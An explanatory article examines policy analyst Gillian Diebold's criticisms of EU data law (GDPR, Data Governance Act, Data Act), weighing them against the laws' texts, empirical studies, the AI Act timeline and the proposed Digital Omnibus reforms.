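# Gillian Diebold on the EU AI Act and European data regulation

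## Diebold's work and the European laws she wrote about

Gillian Diebold was a policy analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank that favours light regulation of data and artificial intelligence (AI). She published there from mid-2021 to October 2023. During that time, the European Union (EU) was enforcing a strict law on personal data, writing two new laws on data sharing and negotiating the AI Act, its general law on AI. Diebold argued that the personal-data law held back useful work with data, and she also criticised the data-sharing laws. She wrote almost nothing about the AI Act under her own name, although her colleagues published on it steadily.

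Gillian Diebold studied communication and political science at the University of Pennsylvania. She worked on data policy and digital inequalities, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *Gillian Diebold* page. The Center is part of a larger think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), whose own *Gillian Diebold* page now lists her as a former policy analyst.

Diebold wrote mostly about the United States. Her early pieces, in the Center for Data Innovation's archive for summer 2021, cover quantum computing and a Supreme Court ruling on web scraping, the automatic copying of data from websites. She then published a series of short interviews with company founders. By spring 2022, according to the Center's listings, she was writing in favour of alternative credit data (signs of creditworthiness from outside the usual credit files) and against South Carolina's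 limits on scraping court records. In 2023 she wrote more about AI, mainly about AI in American schools.

The idea of a "data divide" connects much of this work. In *Introducing the Data Divide*, Diebold defined it as the gap between "the data haves and the data have-nots", and named education, health care and infrastructure spending as areas where people lose out because of it. A health service that holds few records about a community, for example, will plan badly for that community. Her full report, which the Center for Data Innovation published on 22 August 2022, is about the American economy, but the idea partly explains her view of Europe. An analyst who worries most about missing data will see a law that limits collection as having a drawback from the start, whereas privacy advocates start from the worry that organisations know too much.

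### The Center for Data Innovation

The Center's mission, as stated at the end of Diebold's *Comparing Data Policy Priorities Around the World* (2023), is to promote "pragmatic public policies designed to maximize the benefits of data-driven innovation". The Center has staff in Washington, London and Brussels, and describes ITIF as nonprofit and nonpartisan, meaning independent of political parties. The Center's mission still leans toward fewer government restrictions on the use of data, and its papers are best read as advocacy supported by research.

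Critics have also pointed to the people who govern such organisations. The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy* (2021), a hostile article about the Center's forecast of what the AI Act would cost, advised readers to check the biographies of a think tank's board members before trusting its reports. Ties to industry are a good reason to check a number, but they don't show that it is wrong. Much of what Diebold wrote about Europe depends on what the laws say, which anyone can check by reading them.

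### The four laws

All four laws are EU regulations, so they bind people and companies directly in every member state, without national laws to implement them.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. It covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person, and it applies to companies outside Europe that offer goods or services to people there. An organisation needs a legal ground to handle such data, such as the person's consent or a contract with that person which it could not otherwise perform. It must also follow a set of principles, two of which matter most for Diebold's critique. Data minimisation allows an organisation to hold only the personal data it needs for its stated purpose. Purpose limitation, which Diebold calls purpose specification, forbids it to use data collected for one purpose for an incompatible one. For example,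 an online shop may ask for a customer's address to deliver a parcel, but it has no ground to ask for the customer's religion, and it cannot simply give the address to an insurer that wants to set the price of home cover.

The GDPR also gives people the right to see data about them, correct it, take it to another provider and, in many cases, have it deleted. National authorities enforce the law and can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Companies can send personal data outside Europe most simply under an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission, the EU's executive, finds that a foreign country protects the data well enough for it to go there without further safeguards. Without such a decision, the exporter needs some other protection, such as standard contract clauses that the Commission has approved. Diebold calls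 the GDPR "the most stringent data protection law in the world".

The Data Governance Act and the Data Act are meant instead to get more data moving between organisations. The Datasphere Initiative (2022), which works on cross-border data governance, treats them as the two main parts of the EU's data strategy. It also notes that both are meant to stop foreign governments from unlawfully accessing non-personal data held in Europe.

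The Data Governance Act (2022) aims to build trust in data sharing. It regulates data intermediaries, firms that connect data holders with people who want to use the data, and bars them from exploiting the data for their own purposes. It also provides a legal form for data altruism, the voluntary giving of data for purposes in the public interest. For example, a patient could let a registered organisation pass her medical records to researchers. Diebold also credits the Act with the common European data spaces, which are shared arrangements for data in fields such as health, energy and agriculture. She published her main assessment of the Act nineteen days before it began to apply on 24 September 2023, so she could not yet assess how it worked in practice.

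The Data Act deals mostly with connected products. A modern tractor records its location, engine performance and fuel use, and often only the manufacturer can read the data. The Act lets the farmer obtain that data and pass it to an independent repairer. Manufacturers must design new products to allow such access, a duty Diebold describes as data sharing by design. The Act also makes it easier for customers to switch between cloud providers, and lets public bodies demand data from companies in cases of exceptional need, such as a flood. It became law in December 2023 and has applied since September 2025.

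Lawyers who advise on AI are interested in these two laws because AI systems need data from many places. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal guide, counts both among the frameworks that support the use of AI in European industry and public services. Diebold was less optimistic, because she doubted that laws that must comply with the GDPR could make much data available.

The AI Act (2024) regulates AI according to what people use it for. The European AI Office (2026), the Commission's unit for the Act, sorts systems into four tiers:

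| Tier | Examples | What the Act does |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring, manipulation | Bans the practice |
| High risk | Systems for employment, access to education, border control, justice | Sets strict duties before and after sale |
| Limited risk | Chatbots | Requires openness, for example telling people that they are talking to a machine |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters, video games | Adds no specific duties |

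Most of the law's requirements apply to high-risk systems. A company that sells software to rank job applicants, for example, must manage the risks, use suitable data, document how the system works and make it possible for a person to oversee it. These requirements don't apply to the maker of a spam filter. In addition to the risk tiers, the Act sets rules for developers of general-purpose models, the large models that can be used for many purposes and that underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT.

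The Commission's April 2021 draft did not include those last duties. ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), a report by the Center's analyst Benjamin Mueller, describes a draft with three categories of AI: prohibited, high-risk and limited-risk. Criticisms from 2021 therefore concern a different text and may or may not apply to the current law.

### Her writings on Europe

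Three items carry Diebold's views on European policy, all from 2023.

On 8 March 2023 the Center sent the Commission its comments on a draft regulation about European statistics on population and housing. The filing is listed among her publications, though it represents the Center as a whole. The comments are mostly favorable. ITIF's summary mentions four features of the draft that the Center welcomed and one suggested improvement, which concerns the data divide.

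The longest of the three is *Comparing Data Policy Priorities Around the World*, dated 5 September 2023, which she wrote alone. It covers the EU, China, India, Singapore and the United Kingdom. For each, Diebold describes the government's goals for data, how it pursues them, which agencies are in charge and which laws matter. She then compares all five on data protection, data sharing, access across borders and the deliberate production of new data. Diebold ends by advising American policymakers to borrow the policies that suit them. She left the United States out of the comparison because it has no clear national approach.

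This purpose limits what the European part can prove. The EU gets one page of description and some paragraphs of analysis, and Diebold warns that she is not trying to capture every nuance of each country's policies. Her notes on the EU cite the laws and the Commission's explanations of them, while the notes to her recommendations cite ITIF authors, including herself. These notes don't cite any study that measures how the GDPR affected companies or research. Diebold's comparison is therefore good evidence of her views and a fair guide to the laws' aims, but her claims about their effects need support from other sources.

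On 25 September 2023 she discussed the same material on *Marketplace Tech*, an American radio programme and podcast. According to ITIF's summary, she talked about how governments handle privacy differently while designing their data policies around national interests.

The comparison does not include the AI Act, even though the European Parliament had voted on it less than three months before. One possible reason is that the paper is about data policy. Diebold did have AI in mind, though, since she closes by recommending that countries that want to lead in the AI economy loosen their rules on data.

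She also did not write about the Act at any length elsewhere. Her byline appears twice in the Center for Data Innovation's archive of articles on AI from February 2021 to March 2022. One item is an interview with the head of an AI company, and the other is Diebold's *How will the Artificial Intelligence Act affect Europe?* (2021), a four-sentence introduction to a talk by Mueller, posted on 21 September 2021. Her biography also appears on the Center's *EU Preparing for the Global AI Race* page, next to those of Mueller and the Center's founder, Daniel Castro, but that is little evidence of her own views.

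The Center for Data Innovation's Europe listings for July to November 2022 contain three articles on the AI Act by Patrick Grady and two on the Data Act by Kir Nuthi, one of them written with Castro, but none by Diebold on either law. It looks as though the staff divided the topics among themselves. There is no known signed article in which Diebold argues her own view on the AI Act.

### Her publications and the AI Act's calendar

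An EU law of this kind begins with a proposal from the Commission. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, each adopt a position on it. Negotiators from the three institutions then meet in private, in what is called a trilogue, to agree on one text, and Parliament and the Council vote on the result. For the AI Act, this process took more than three years. The negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (2024), an account of the Act by the law firm Crowell & Moring. *EU AI Act 101*, by the law firm Lewis Silkin, gives the dates of the last formal steps.

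| Date | EU legislation | Diebold |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the AI Act | |
| 21 September 2021 | | Post introducing Mueller's talk on the AI Act |
| February 2022 | Commission proposes the Data Act | |
| April 2022 | Parliament approves the Data Governance Act | |
| 22 August 2022 | | Report on the data divide in the United States |
| 8 March 2023 | | Filing on EU population and housing statistics |
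| June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position on the AI Act | |
| 5 September 2023 | | Comparison of data policies |
| 25 September 2023 | | *Marketplace Tech* interview |
| 2 October 2023 | | Last listed publication, on models of data sharing |
| 8 December 2023 | Political agreement on the AI Act | |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament votes for the agreed AI Act | |
| 21 May 2024 | Council approves the AI Act | |
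| 1 August 2024 | AI Act enters into force | |

Her last listed publication came about ten weeks before the political agreement, so she wrote nothing at the Center about the final deal or the resulting law. The Act's first bans took effect in February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models took effect that August. Of the four laws, only the GDPR had been in effect long enough during her time at the Center for anyone to measure its effects.

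## The case against the GDPR

Gillian Diebold accepts that countries need data protection laws. In a radio interview transcribed in Marketplace's *How countries around the world shape their data policy* (2023), she called it "pretty universal at this point" that the United States needs comprehensive privacy legislation. In her September 2023 comparison, she also supports letting people see, move, correct and delete the data held about them, within limits. She objects to two of the GDPR's principles, data minimisation and purpose limitation, and to applying them to all personal data, sensitive or not.

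### The argument

The comparison states this position in a few sentences. More of the reasoning is in a filing of 7 July 2023, in which the Center for Data Innovation (2023) answered a request from the White House science office for views on national AI priorities. Diebold signed it with her colleague Hodan Omaar and with Sean Davis of ITIF's clean-energy centre. The filing concerns American policy, and its target is a set of White House principles that recommended collecting data only for specific, narrow goals. That recommendation closely resembles the GDPR's rules, so the objections carry over. Together the two documents make this argument:

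1. Innovation depends on reusing data whose value nobody knows in advance. A start-up cannot tell at the outset which data will matter most, and an established firm may find a new product by going back over old records.
2. Data minimisation and purpose limitation block this, because both tie data to a purpose named at the start.
3. Beyond a baseline of protection, stricter rules do not make people trust digital services more or use them more. They do raise costs and lower quality.
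4. Strict rules should therefore cover sensitive data, such as medical histories and financial information, while ordinary data should carry lighter duties.

Diebold describes the rule in the conclusion as risk-based data protection. According to the filing, many current AI systems could not have trained on existing datasets if organisations had followed strict data minimisation rules.

The conclusion also assumes that the lost innovation matters more than the privacy that the wider rules protect, which neither document defends. EU law starts from privacy instead. *Navigating the European Union’s AI and health data framework* (Scott, 2026) explains that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights makes the protection of personal data a right. Someone who shares that starting point could accept all of Diebold's factual claims and still want to keep the GDPR as it is.

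### The charge of contradiction

Diebold also accuses the EU of contradicting itself. She wrote that European policymakers have issued many statements in favour of data-driven innovation, yet their data protection law restricts data sharing. Later laws have to make sharing feasible "within the confines of the GDPR". In the Marketplace interview, she argued that a country can't go "full steam ahead on privacy" and then backtrack when it notices that its economy isn't growing.

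Diebold offers Singapore and the United Kingdom as better models. She says Singapore dropped the data minimisation principle and made personal data easier to collect and use. Since 2021 its law has let businesses use personal data without consent in certain situations, under a "legitimate interests exception". Britain had a bill before Parliament that would have given businesses and the police easier access to personal data. Diebold told Marketplace that the British were trying "to drive in both lanes at once", an approach she thought difficult but probably best.

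These countries' laws differ less from the GDPR than they appear to. The GDPR, too, lets a company use personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not outweigh. Singapore's law still includes a purpose limitation duty. The British bill lapsed before the 2024 election, and its replacement, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, kept both of the principles that Diebold wants to drop. Diebold notes that India's draft law also contained both, yet she presents India as a country that balances protection with use. These countries show that governments can loosen data rules slightly, but none of them had adopted the rule she recommends.

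The alleged contradiction is a trade-off between conflicting aims, which most laws contain. The GDPR's first article names both aims, protecting people and letting personal data move freely within the EU. Scott credits the law with giving 27 countries and 450 million people a shared baseline, which makes it easier to pool data across borders inside the EU. Whether the EU is defeating its own goals depends on how much the law restricts some uses of data and how much it eases others, which Diebold did not try to measure.

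### What the GDPR lets companies do

Diebold plausibly argues that innovators cannot know in advance which data will prove valuable, and this is the strongest part of her case. Her claim that the GDPR blocks them needs qualification, because the law has different rules for collecting data and reusing it.

Purpose limitation forbids only new uses of data that are incompatible with the original purpose. A company judges compatibility by considering the link between the old and new purposes, the setting in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the likely consequences for people, and safeguards such as encryption. A bicycle-hire firm that keeps trip records for billing could probably use them to decide where to put new docking stations, but it probably could not sell each rider's trips to advertisers. The law also treats scientific research and statistics as compatible with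 the original purpose if there are safeguards, and its preamble includes privately funded work in its definition of research. The GDPR does not cover truly anonymous data.

Under these provisions, a company must still judge for itself whether a new use of data is compatible with the original purpose, and it faces a fine if a regulator later disagrees. It also cannot collect extra data merely because they might prove useful one day, since minimisation applies from the moment of collection. Diebold is therefore right about speculative collection but only partly right about reuse.

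*The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), an overview by legal scholars, makes a similar distinction between business models. It predicts that the law will restrain some businesses that depend heavily on personal information, push companies to handle data in-house, and favour those that deal directly with their customers over outside advertising firms. On that view, the GDPR reduces innovation in some places and also shifts it from some firms to others.

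The GDPR's requirements also vary with the risk and the type of data. Articles 24 and 32 require organisations to match their compliance and security measures to the risk that their use of data poses to people, so a hospital needs stronger protection than a chess club. Article 35 requires a formal impact assessment only where the risk is likely to be high. The GDPR also has special restrictions for data about health, religion, ethnic origin, sexual orientation and a few other matters. Financial information, which Diebold counts as sensitive, is not on that list.

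The two principles Diebold dislikes, purpose limitation and data minimisation, apply whatever the level of risk. A chess club must name a purpose for its membership list and keep the list to what it needs, just as a hospital must for its records. The disagreement is therefore about whether ordinary data should be exempt from these two principles, which is a narrower question than whether rules should be risk-based or uniform.

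Ordinary data can reveal sensitive facts. A shopping history may show that a customer is pregnant, and a phone's location on Friday afternoons or Sunday mornings may show its owner's religion. In August 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on such a case from Lithuania, where officials had to declare their interests publicly. The court held that publishing the name of an official's partner can disclose the official's sexual orientation, and that the stricter rules for sensitive data therefore apply.

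This creates a problem for Diebold's rule however "sensitive" is defined. If the term covers only data that are obviously sensitive, a company can collect ordinary data under the lighter rules and infer sensitive facts from them. If it also covers data from which a company could infer such facts, fewer data will count as ordinary as inference tools improve. Lawmakers could try to regulate the inference, for example by forbidding retailers to predict pregnancy without consent. Diebold did not propose this, and it would bring back a limit on the purposes for which companies can use data.

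### Evidence on trust and use

The 2023 filing cites a single source, an ITIF paper from July 2018, for the claim that stricter rules do not raise trust or use. The GDPR had applied for two months by then, so the paper could offer little evidence of its effects.

Later evidence on web use partly supports the claim. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) followed 6,387 websites in 24 industries for 18 months after the law took effect. Weekly visits were down 4.88 percent at three months and 10.02 percent at 18 months. The drop was concentrated among the smallest sites and those people visit for pleasure. Nearly a quarter of the sites ended up with significant gains.

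On average, the stricter law did not bring people online more often. But visits are a poor measure of trust, since a consent banner may annoy a visitor who trusts the site. The study also found smaller declines on sites with the most sensitive data, where people may value protection more. If so, the result fits Diebold's view that strict rules do the most good for sensitive data, but it also suggests that strong protection can support use in some settings.

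### Evidence on costs and innovation

The best-known evidence for her side is *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), a study of 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave the store and that the arrival of new apps fell by half. In the study's model of demand and entry, the GDPR reduced both consumers' gains from apps and their total use of apps by about a third in the long run.

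Diebold's parent institute publicised these results in May 2022, more than a year before her comparison, writing that the law had "forced" more than a third of apps out (ITIF, 2022). In the Technology Policy Institute's *Joel Waldfogel on Privacy and Innovation*, Waldfogel, who co-wrote the study, explains that the departing apps had so few users that their developers did not think it worth making them comply. He considers the fall in new apps much more important.

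The fall in new apps matters for Diebold's argument because developers cannot predict which apps will succeed. According to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary by the American research bureau that issued the study, entry fell by 47 percent and the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40 percent. If the law had deterred only apps that would have failed, the number of successes would have fallen much less.

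The same summary reports that European apps became less intrusive. Janßen and colleagues did not put a value on that benefit, so their figures cannot show whether the law did more harm than good. The one-third loss to consumers comes from a model and is less certain than the counts of apps.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (October 2026) reviews several other studies, which look at companies' accounts and computing. Demirer and colleagues compared European firms with similar American ones and found that the Europeans cut data storage by 26 percent and data processing by 15 percent, which matches the effect of a 22 percent rise in the cost of data. Frey and Presidente studied firms around the world and found that the GDPR lowered technology companies' profits by about 2.1 percent without lowering their sales, and that smaller firms bore more of the burden. Johnson and colleagues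 found that websites moved toward the largest suppliers of web technology after May 2018, because those suppliers could best afford to comply.

The 26 percent cut in storage is the result closest to the mechanism Diebold describes, but it can also be read as the law working as intended, since data minimisation is supposed to make companies hold less data. The cut is a loss only if the missing data would have produced something worth more than the privacy gained, and storage figures can't show that. The review notes that none of these studies measures the privacy benefit, since such benefits do not appear in firms' accounts.

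These results also describe the GDPR as a whole. App developers had to honour users' rights over their data as well, and Diebold would keep those rights, so some of the measured costs would remain under her rule. The evidence supports her claim that the GDPR is expensive. It also shows that small firms pay the most, which she did not stress. It doesn't show how much of the cost comes from minimisation and purpose limitation, so it can't show how much her reform would save.

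### Transfers abroad

Diebold wrote that the EU "prohibits the transfer of EU data" to any country without rules equivalent to the GDPR. This is legally wrong, because an adequacy decision is only one of several legal ways to transfer data. Scott notes that, besides standard contractual clauses, companies can use binding corporate rules, which are a company group's internal data rules, approved by a regulator. The GDPR also has exceptions, called derogations, for particular situations. For example, a French travel agent can send a customer's name to a hotel in a country with no adequacy decision, because the booking requires it.

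Even for an adequacy decision, a country does not have to copy the GDPR. The legal test is "essential equivalence", meaning substantially the same level of protection. Diebold points out that the United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Yet on 10 July 2023, eight weeks before her report appeared, the Commission adopted an adequacy decision for American companies that sign up to the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, a set of privacy commitments.

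Her claim is more accurate as a description of the pressure on companies. The EU's highest court struck down earlier arrangements with the United States in 2015 and 2020, after complaints by the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems. The judges found that American law did not protect Europeans' data well enough. A company that relies on standard clauses must also check whether the laws of the destination country undermine them. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Facebook users' data to the United States under such clauses. The current framework also faces legal challenges, and Scott wrote in April 2026 that the courts had not fully settled whether it was legal. A newer EU law adds a separate permission requirement for health data and pushes companies to analyse the data inside Europe.

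Diebold sorts countries by their approach to foreign access. She calls China "data nationalist", Singapore and the United Kingdom "data liberal", and the EU "data interventionist", because the EU makes data flows depend on other countries' privacy rules. India's position was still unclear. The labels match the title of a 2022 article she cites, in which Nigel Cory urges data liberals to fight back against the other two groups, so they are evaluative as well as descriptive.

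The labels "liberal" and "interventionist" also exaggerate the differences. Britain and Singapore, the "liberal" countries, both put conditions on sending personal data abroad. British law kept the GDPR's system for transfers, including adequacy findings for foreign countries. Singapore requires the company sending the data to make sure that the recipient protects it to a comparable standard. The EU differs in that its executive publicly judges whole countries, which gives foreign governments a reason to change their laws. Diebold's word "interventionist" does describe that influence.

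Diebold goes further by comparing the EU with China. She wrote that the two disagree on the method and reasoning for controlling data but "still engage in similar activities", and in the interview she said that both limit outsiders' access. Both put conditions on data exports. But China, by her own account, requires data to stay in the country and gives its government near-total access to it. The GDPR has no general requirement to store data in Europe, and the court struck down the American arrangements partly to protect Europeans from government surveillance. The two systems are similar for a foreign company that wants to move data out, but they have little in common for the person whose data it is.

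### The Draghi report and the Digital Omnibus

Diebold's general complaint that European rules hold back growth soon gained support in Brussels. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, published a report on European competitiveness for the European Commission. According to Scott, the report named complex and burdensome regulation as one cause of the EU's economic weakness compared with the United States and China. There is no sign that Diebold's work influenced the report.

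The Commission responded in November 2025 with the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR, cookie rules, the Data Act and, in a separate proposal, the AI Act. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) puts the promised saving at €5 billion by 2029.

Two of the proposed changes to the GDPR caused most of the dispute. One would narrow the definition of personal data, so that data would not always count as personal just because someone could use it to identify a person. The other would make it easier for companies to use personal data for AI by treating this use as a legitimate interest.

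The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that it rejected the new definition and kept the easier route for AI. Its position would also allow the use of sensitive data in AI training and biometric verification, with safeguards. The EU's data protection authorities had opposed the new definition in a joint opinion. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, said the definition "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

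The privacy group noyb, for which Schrems speaks, attacked the AI clause. Its *AI*, published on 23 October, argues that companies could use almost any personal data "in the context of AI", including old social media posts and data about people who were never their customers, without asking anyone. The safeguards the Council mentions, such as a right to object in certain cases, already exist in the GDPR. The group also complains that the Commission carried out no fundamental rights assessment, and it expects large American companies, which already hold the most data, to benefit most. If so, loosening the rules could favour big firms, as the studies found introducing them did.

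A study by the European Trade Union Institute, described on netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page, concludes that the proposal would weaken workers' data rights. In September 2026 the technologist Berjon, in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, accepted that European rules had become too complex but argued that most of the proposed changes would work against the Commission's aims. In his view, businesses invest where rules are clear and protections are dependable. Business groups want more simplification. *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, from the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, accuses the Council of retreating from it.

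None of this has yet changed the GDPR. The trilogue cannot start until the European Parliament has a position. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking*. Svenskt Näringsliv reported that Parliament's negotiations were on hold in early December 2026 because of a split within its largest group, the centre-right European People's Party.

The slow progress fits Diebold's warning that a country can't easily backtrack on privacy. The reform itself fits her proposal less well. She wanted lighter rules for ordinary data and strict ones for sensitive data, but the Council's text loosens the rules for one technology, including for sensitive data.

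## European rules on data sharing and data collection

In her September 2023 comparison, Gillian Diebold treated data protection as only one part of data policy. She also wanted governments to remove legal barriers to voluntary sharing, cut red tape between public bodies and invest in producing new data. For the United States, she proposed a National Data Foundation that would fund data the way the government funds science and write technical standards for sharing.

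This view treats data as a factor of production, an input to the economy like labour or capital. *Using data as a production factor* (2025), a policy brief from the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel, explains how data differ from other inputs. Many organisations can use the same data at once for different purposes, which they cannot do with a machine. Data also become more useful when pooled, as when a navigation app combines the movements of many drivers. But a company that gains nothing from other people's use of its data has little reason to share them, so many worthwhile uses never happen, which gives governments a reason to step in.

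The brief cites Diebold's comparison once, for the statement that the view of data as a production factor driving international competitiveness "is gaining traction globally". Her comparison supports this, since it describes how China has officially classified data as a factor of production. The brief does not cite her criticism of European law, and Bruegel partly disagrees with her about the GDPR. The brief says the law helps reuse by letting people move their data from one company to a competitor, but that the process is too slow in practice.

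### The Data Act's duties on manufacturers

Diebold says the EU works against its own economic aims by imposing costly requirements, including "device design mandates". She means the Data Act's requirement that connected products be designed so that users can access the data. It applies to products placed on the market after 12 September 2026, a year after most of the Act began to apply. Diebold does not estimate the requirement's cost or develop the objection further.

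The objection is hard to reconcile with Diebold's own recommendation that rules should "enable data sharing by default". She could reply that enabling means permitting, since she also asks for fewer barriers to voluntary sharing, and a manufacturer that must redesign its product is not sharing voluntarily. But a tractor maker that earns money from repairs has a good reason not to share data with independent repairers. To defeat the case for the duty, Diebold would need to show that redesign costs more than the access is worth, or that a cheaper remedy would open up the data, and she shows neither.

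Bruegel also criticises the Data Act, but for doing too little to open up data. Users get their product's data free and in real time, but the manufacturer may charge any other company that receives them at the user's request. If a farmer has a tractor's data sent to a repairer and the repairer passes the charge on, the farmer pays for the data twice, having already paid for the tractor that produced them. The Act also forbids anyone to use the data to design a competing product. It bars transfers to the largest online platforms, so the owner of a smart home appliance could not send its data to an Android phone or an iPhone.

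The brief recommends abolishing these charges and restrictions and extending the right of access to cover data from services. It was published in January 2025, before the Act applied, so its case rests on economic theory. Both critics want more reuse of data, but Diebold's complaint would support lighter duties on manufacturers, while Bruegel's would support heavier ones.

### Data altruism and private firms

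Diebold's other objection concerns data altruism, the donation of data under the Data Governance Act. In the summary table of her comparison, she writes that the EU's provisions "exclude private firms from participation", but on her EU page in the same document, she writes that individuals and "certain businesses can donate their data".

The Data Governance Act distinguishes those who donate data from the organisations that collect it. Individuals can consent to the use of their personal data, and data holders, including companies, can allow the use of their non-personal data. An organisation that collects such data can register as a recognised data altruism organisation only if it is non-profit and legally independent of any for-profit business. A phone company could therefore give a registered health charity anonymous counts of journeys between towns, but it could not itself register. Registration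 is voluntary, so the company could also run its own donation programme without the official label.

The table is accurate only if "participation" means registration. Diebold goes further in the conclusion and accuses the EU of "data-sharing mechanisms that disallow private sector involvement". According to a draft from the Council of the EU (2026), the Data Governance Act regulates the reuse of protected public-sector data, data intermediation and data altruism. Private firms can use public-sector data and work as intermediaries. The non-profit rule applies only to registered altruism organisations.

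Diebold's colleague Hodan Omaar had made the narrower point earlier and more carefully, in a report on data about how people move around (Omaar, 2022). The report is dated 28 March 2022, shortly before the European Parliament approved the Act. Her first recommendation was to let for-profit firms join the registers of recognised organisations. She quoted the definition that allows data holders to give non-personal data, so she knew that firms could be donors. Diebold's comparison does not cite her report.

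Omaar argues that companies hold much of the best mobility data and can do good with them. In Mozambique, Vodafone supplied more than 80 billion call records, with the callers' identities replaced by codes. Researchers combined these with maps of malaria cases and found that people in the south moved more among southern districts than to and from the north. This suggested that clearing malaria from the southernmost provinces could also protect neighbouring countries. Omaar adds that a company can keep using data it has given away, unlike money. She concludes that a firm can pursue profit and altruism at once.

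Even so, registration would probably change little for most firms, because it removes none of the obstacles Omaar lists: the cost of removing identifying details, the risk that competitors exploit the data, possible damage to the firm's reputation and, above all, unclear law on what a firm may share and with whom. The non-profit rule may also reassure donors who would hesitate to give their medical records to a for-profit organisation.

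There is also reason to doubt that excluding firms holds back data altruism. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, points out that most data sharing happens outside the Act's mechanisms, and complains that the Commission has proposed a reform without finding out why uptake failed. Until someone finds out, the claim about excluding firms remains a guess.

### Changes in the Digital Omnibus

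The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal, which has not become law, would repeal the Data Governance Act and move its rules into the Data Act. According to *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, a European Parliament summary, the Data Act would also absorb two laws on open public-sector data and the free flow of non-personal data. MediaLaws' *The Data Omnibus*, a legal analysis, calls the changes to data governance substantive and says the wider debate has overlooked them.

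Some of the changes fit Diebold's advice. *Regulating Data*, a guide by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, explains that the new Data Act would keep the existing ban on forcing companies to store non-personal data in a particular EU country. Diebold opposes such storage requirements everywhere. The law firm Taylor Wessing describes a single set of rules for the reuse of public-sector data, under which access would generally be free and public bodies could not make exclusive deals. The proposal would also protect micro and small enterprises from certain data requests and exempt small businesses from some rules on switching between cloud providers.

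The proposal does less to address her two specific objections. The Parliament's summary of the changes to the Data Act lists no repeal of the design duty, and moving the altruism rules into another law does not in itself open the register to companies. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* also notes that the proposal does not address several points that businesses had wanted amended or clarified. Manufacturers may gain more from the position the member states adopted in October 2026. Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that this position would protect trade secrets, which manufacturers often give as a reason for withholding product data.

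EDRi opposes the package. It warns that the changes to data sharing would weaken people's rights and concentrate control in the companies that already hold the data.

### The filing on population statistics

Diebold came to view European regulation much more favourably through work on the data divide, the inequalities that arise when organisations collect or use too little data about some people.

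In January 2023 the Commission proposed a regulation that would replace separate EU rules on censuses, migration and population figures with one framework. Two months later the Center for Data Innovation submitted *Feedback to the European Commission on the Draft European Statistics on Population*, which is listed among Diebold's publications. In it, the Center begins by commending the Commission and cites Diebold's data divide report twice.

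It first praises the draft's common definitions. Countries that define residence differently produce figures that aren't comparable, and a narrow definition can leave people out. The draft defined "usual residence" and "living quarters" broadly enough to cover people without permanent homes, and included residents regardless of citizenship.

The filing also supports what it describes as a requirement for national authorities to share population data with one another and with Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Limits on sharing had made it harder to track the spread of COVID-19 and had left policymakers short of information about Ukrainians in the EU and about EU citizens who returned to their home countries after Brexit.

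The Center for Data Innovation argued that most population figures arrived too late to help in a pandemic or a war. The draft would make countries publish on a common schedule and would let the Commission request extra datasets when needed. It would also encourage statisticians to develop new data sources.

In its filing, the Center mainly asked for a definition of "hard-to-reach" groups, which the draft instructed countries to capture or estimate but did not define. It gave people with disabilities as an example of a group that official figures often miss. It also asked the Commission to clarify which measures countries should take to count such groups.

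The filing thus supports compulsory data sharing, which Diebold criticised in the Data Act. The two positions are compatible, because the Data Act puts duties on businesses and the other law puts them on governments. Still, the filing accepts that voluntary sharing had failed among public authorities, and it is at least as likely to fail among competing companies.

### What became of the request

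The European Parliament adopted its position on 24 April 2024 by 433 votes to 116, with 23 abstentions. The position included a definition of groups who face barriers to inclusion in statistics. Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's work, shows an early version among the 155 amendments that members proposed in committee, which referred to "a real or perceived barrier" to full and representative inclusion. The European Parliament's *Statistics on population and housing* (2024) added that the barrier may arise because the figures do not cover the group or because they lack the details needed to identify its members.

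In a new passage for the preamble, the Parliament also asked countries to "bridge that data divide" so that the missing data would not lead to "social and economic inequalities". They were to do this by developing strategies for finding, contacting, persuading and interviewing people in these groups.

The Parliament and the Council reached a deal in May 2025, and the final law followed in November. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2458* (2025) keeps the definition almost word for word but drops the phrase "data divide". The final preamble refers to capturing "the best possible picture of society", and countries are asked only to "strive" for accurate coverage. Its examples are people in institutions, people with disabilities, homeless people, people with a migrant background and stateless people. The Parliament had also listed people over 75.

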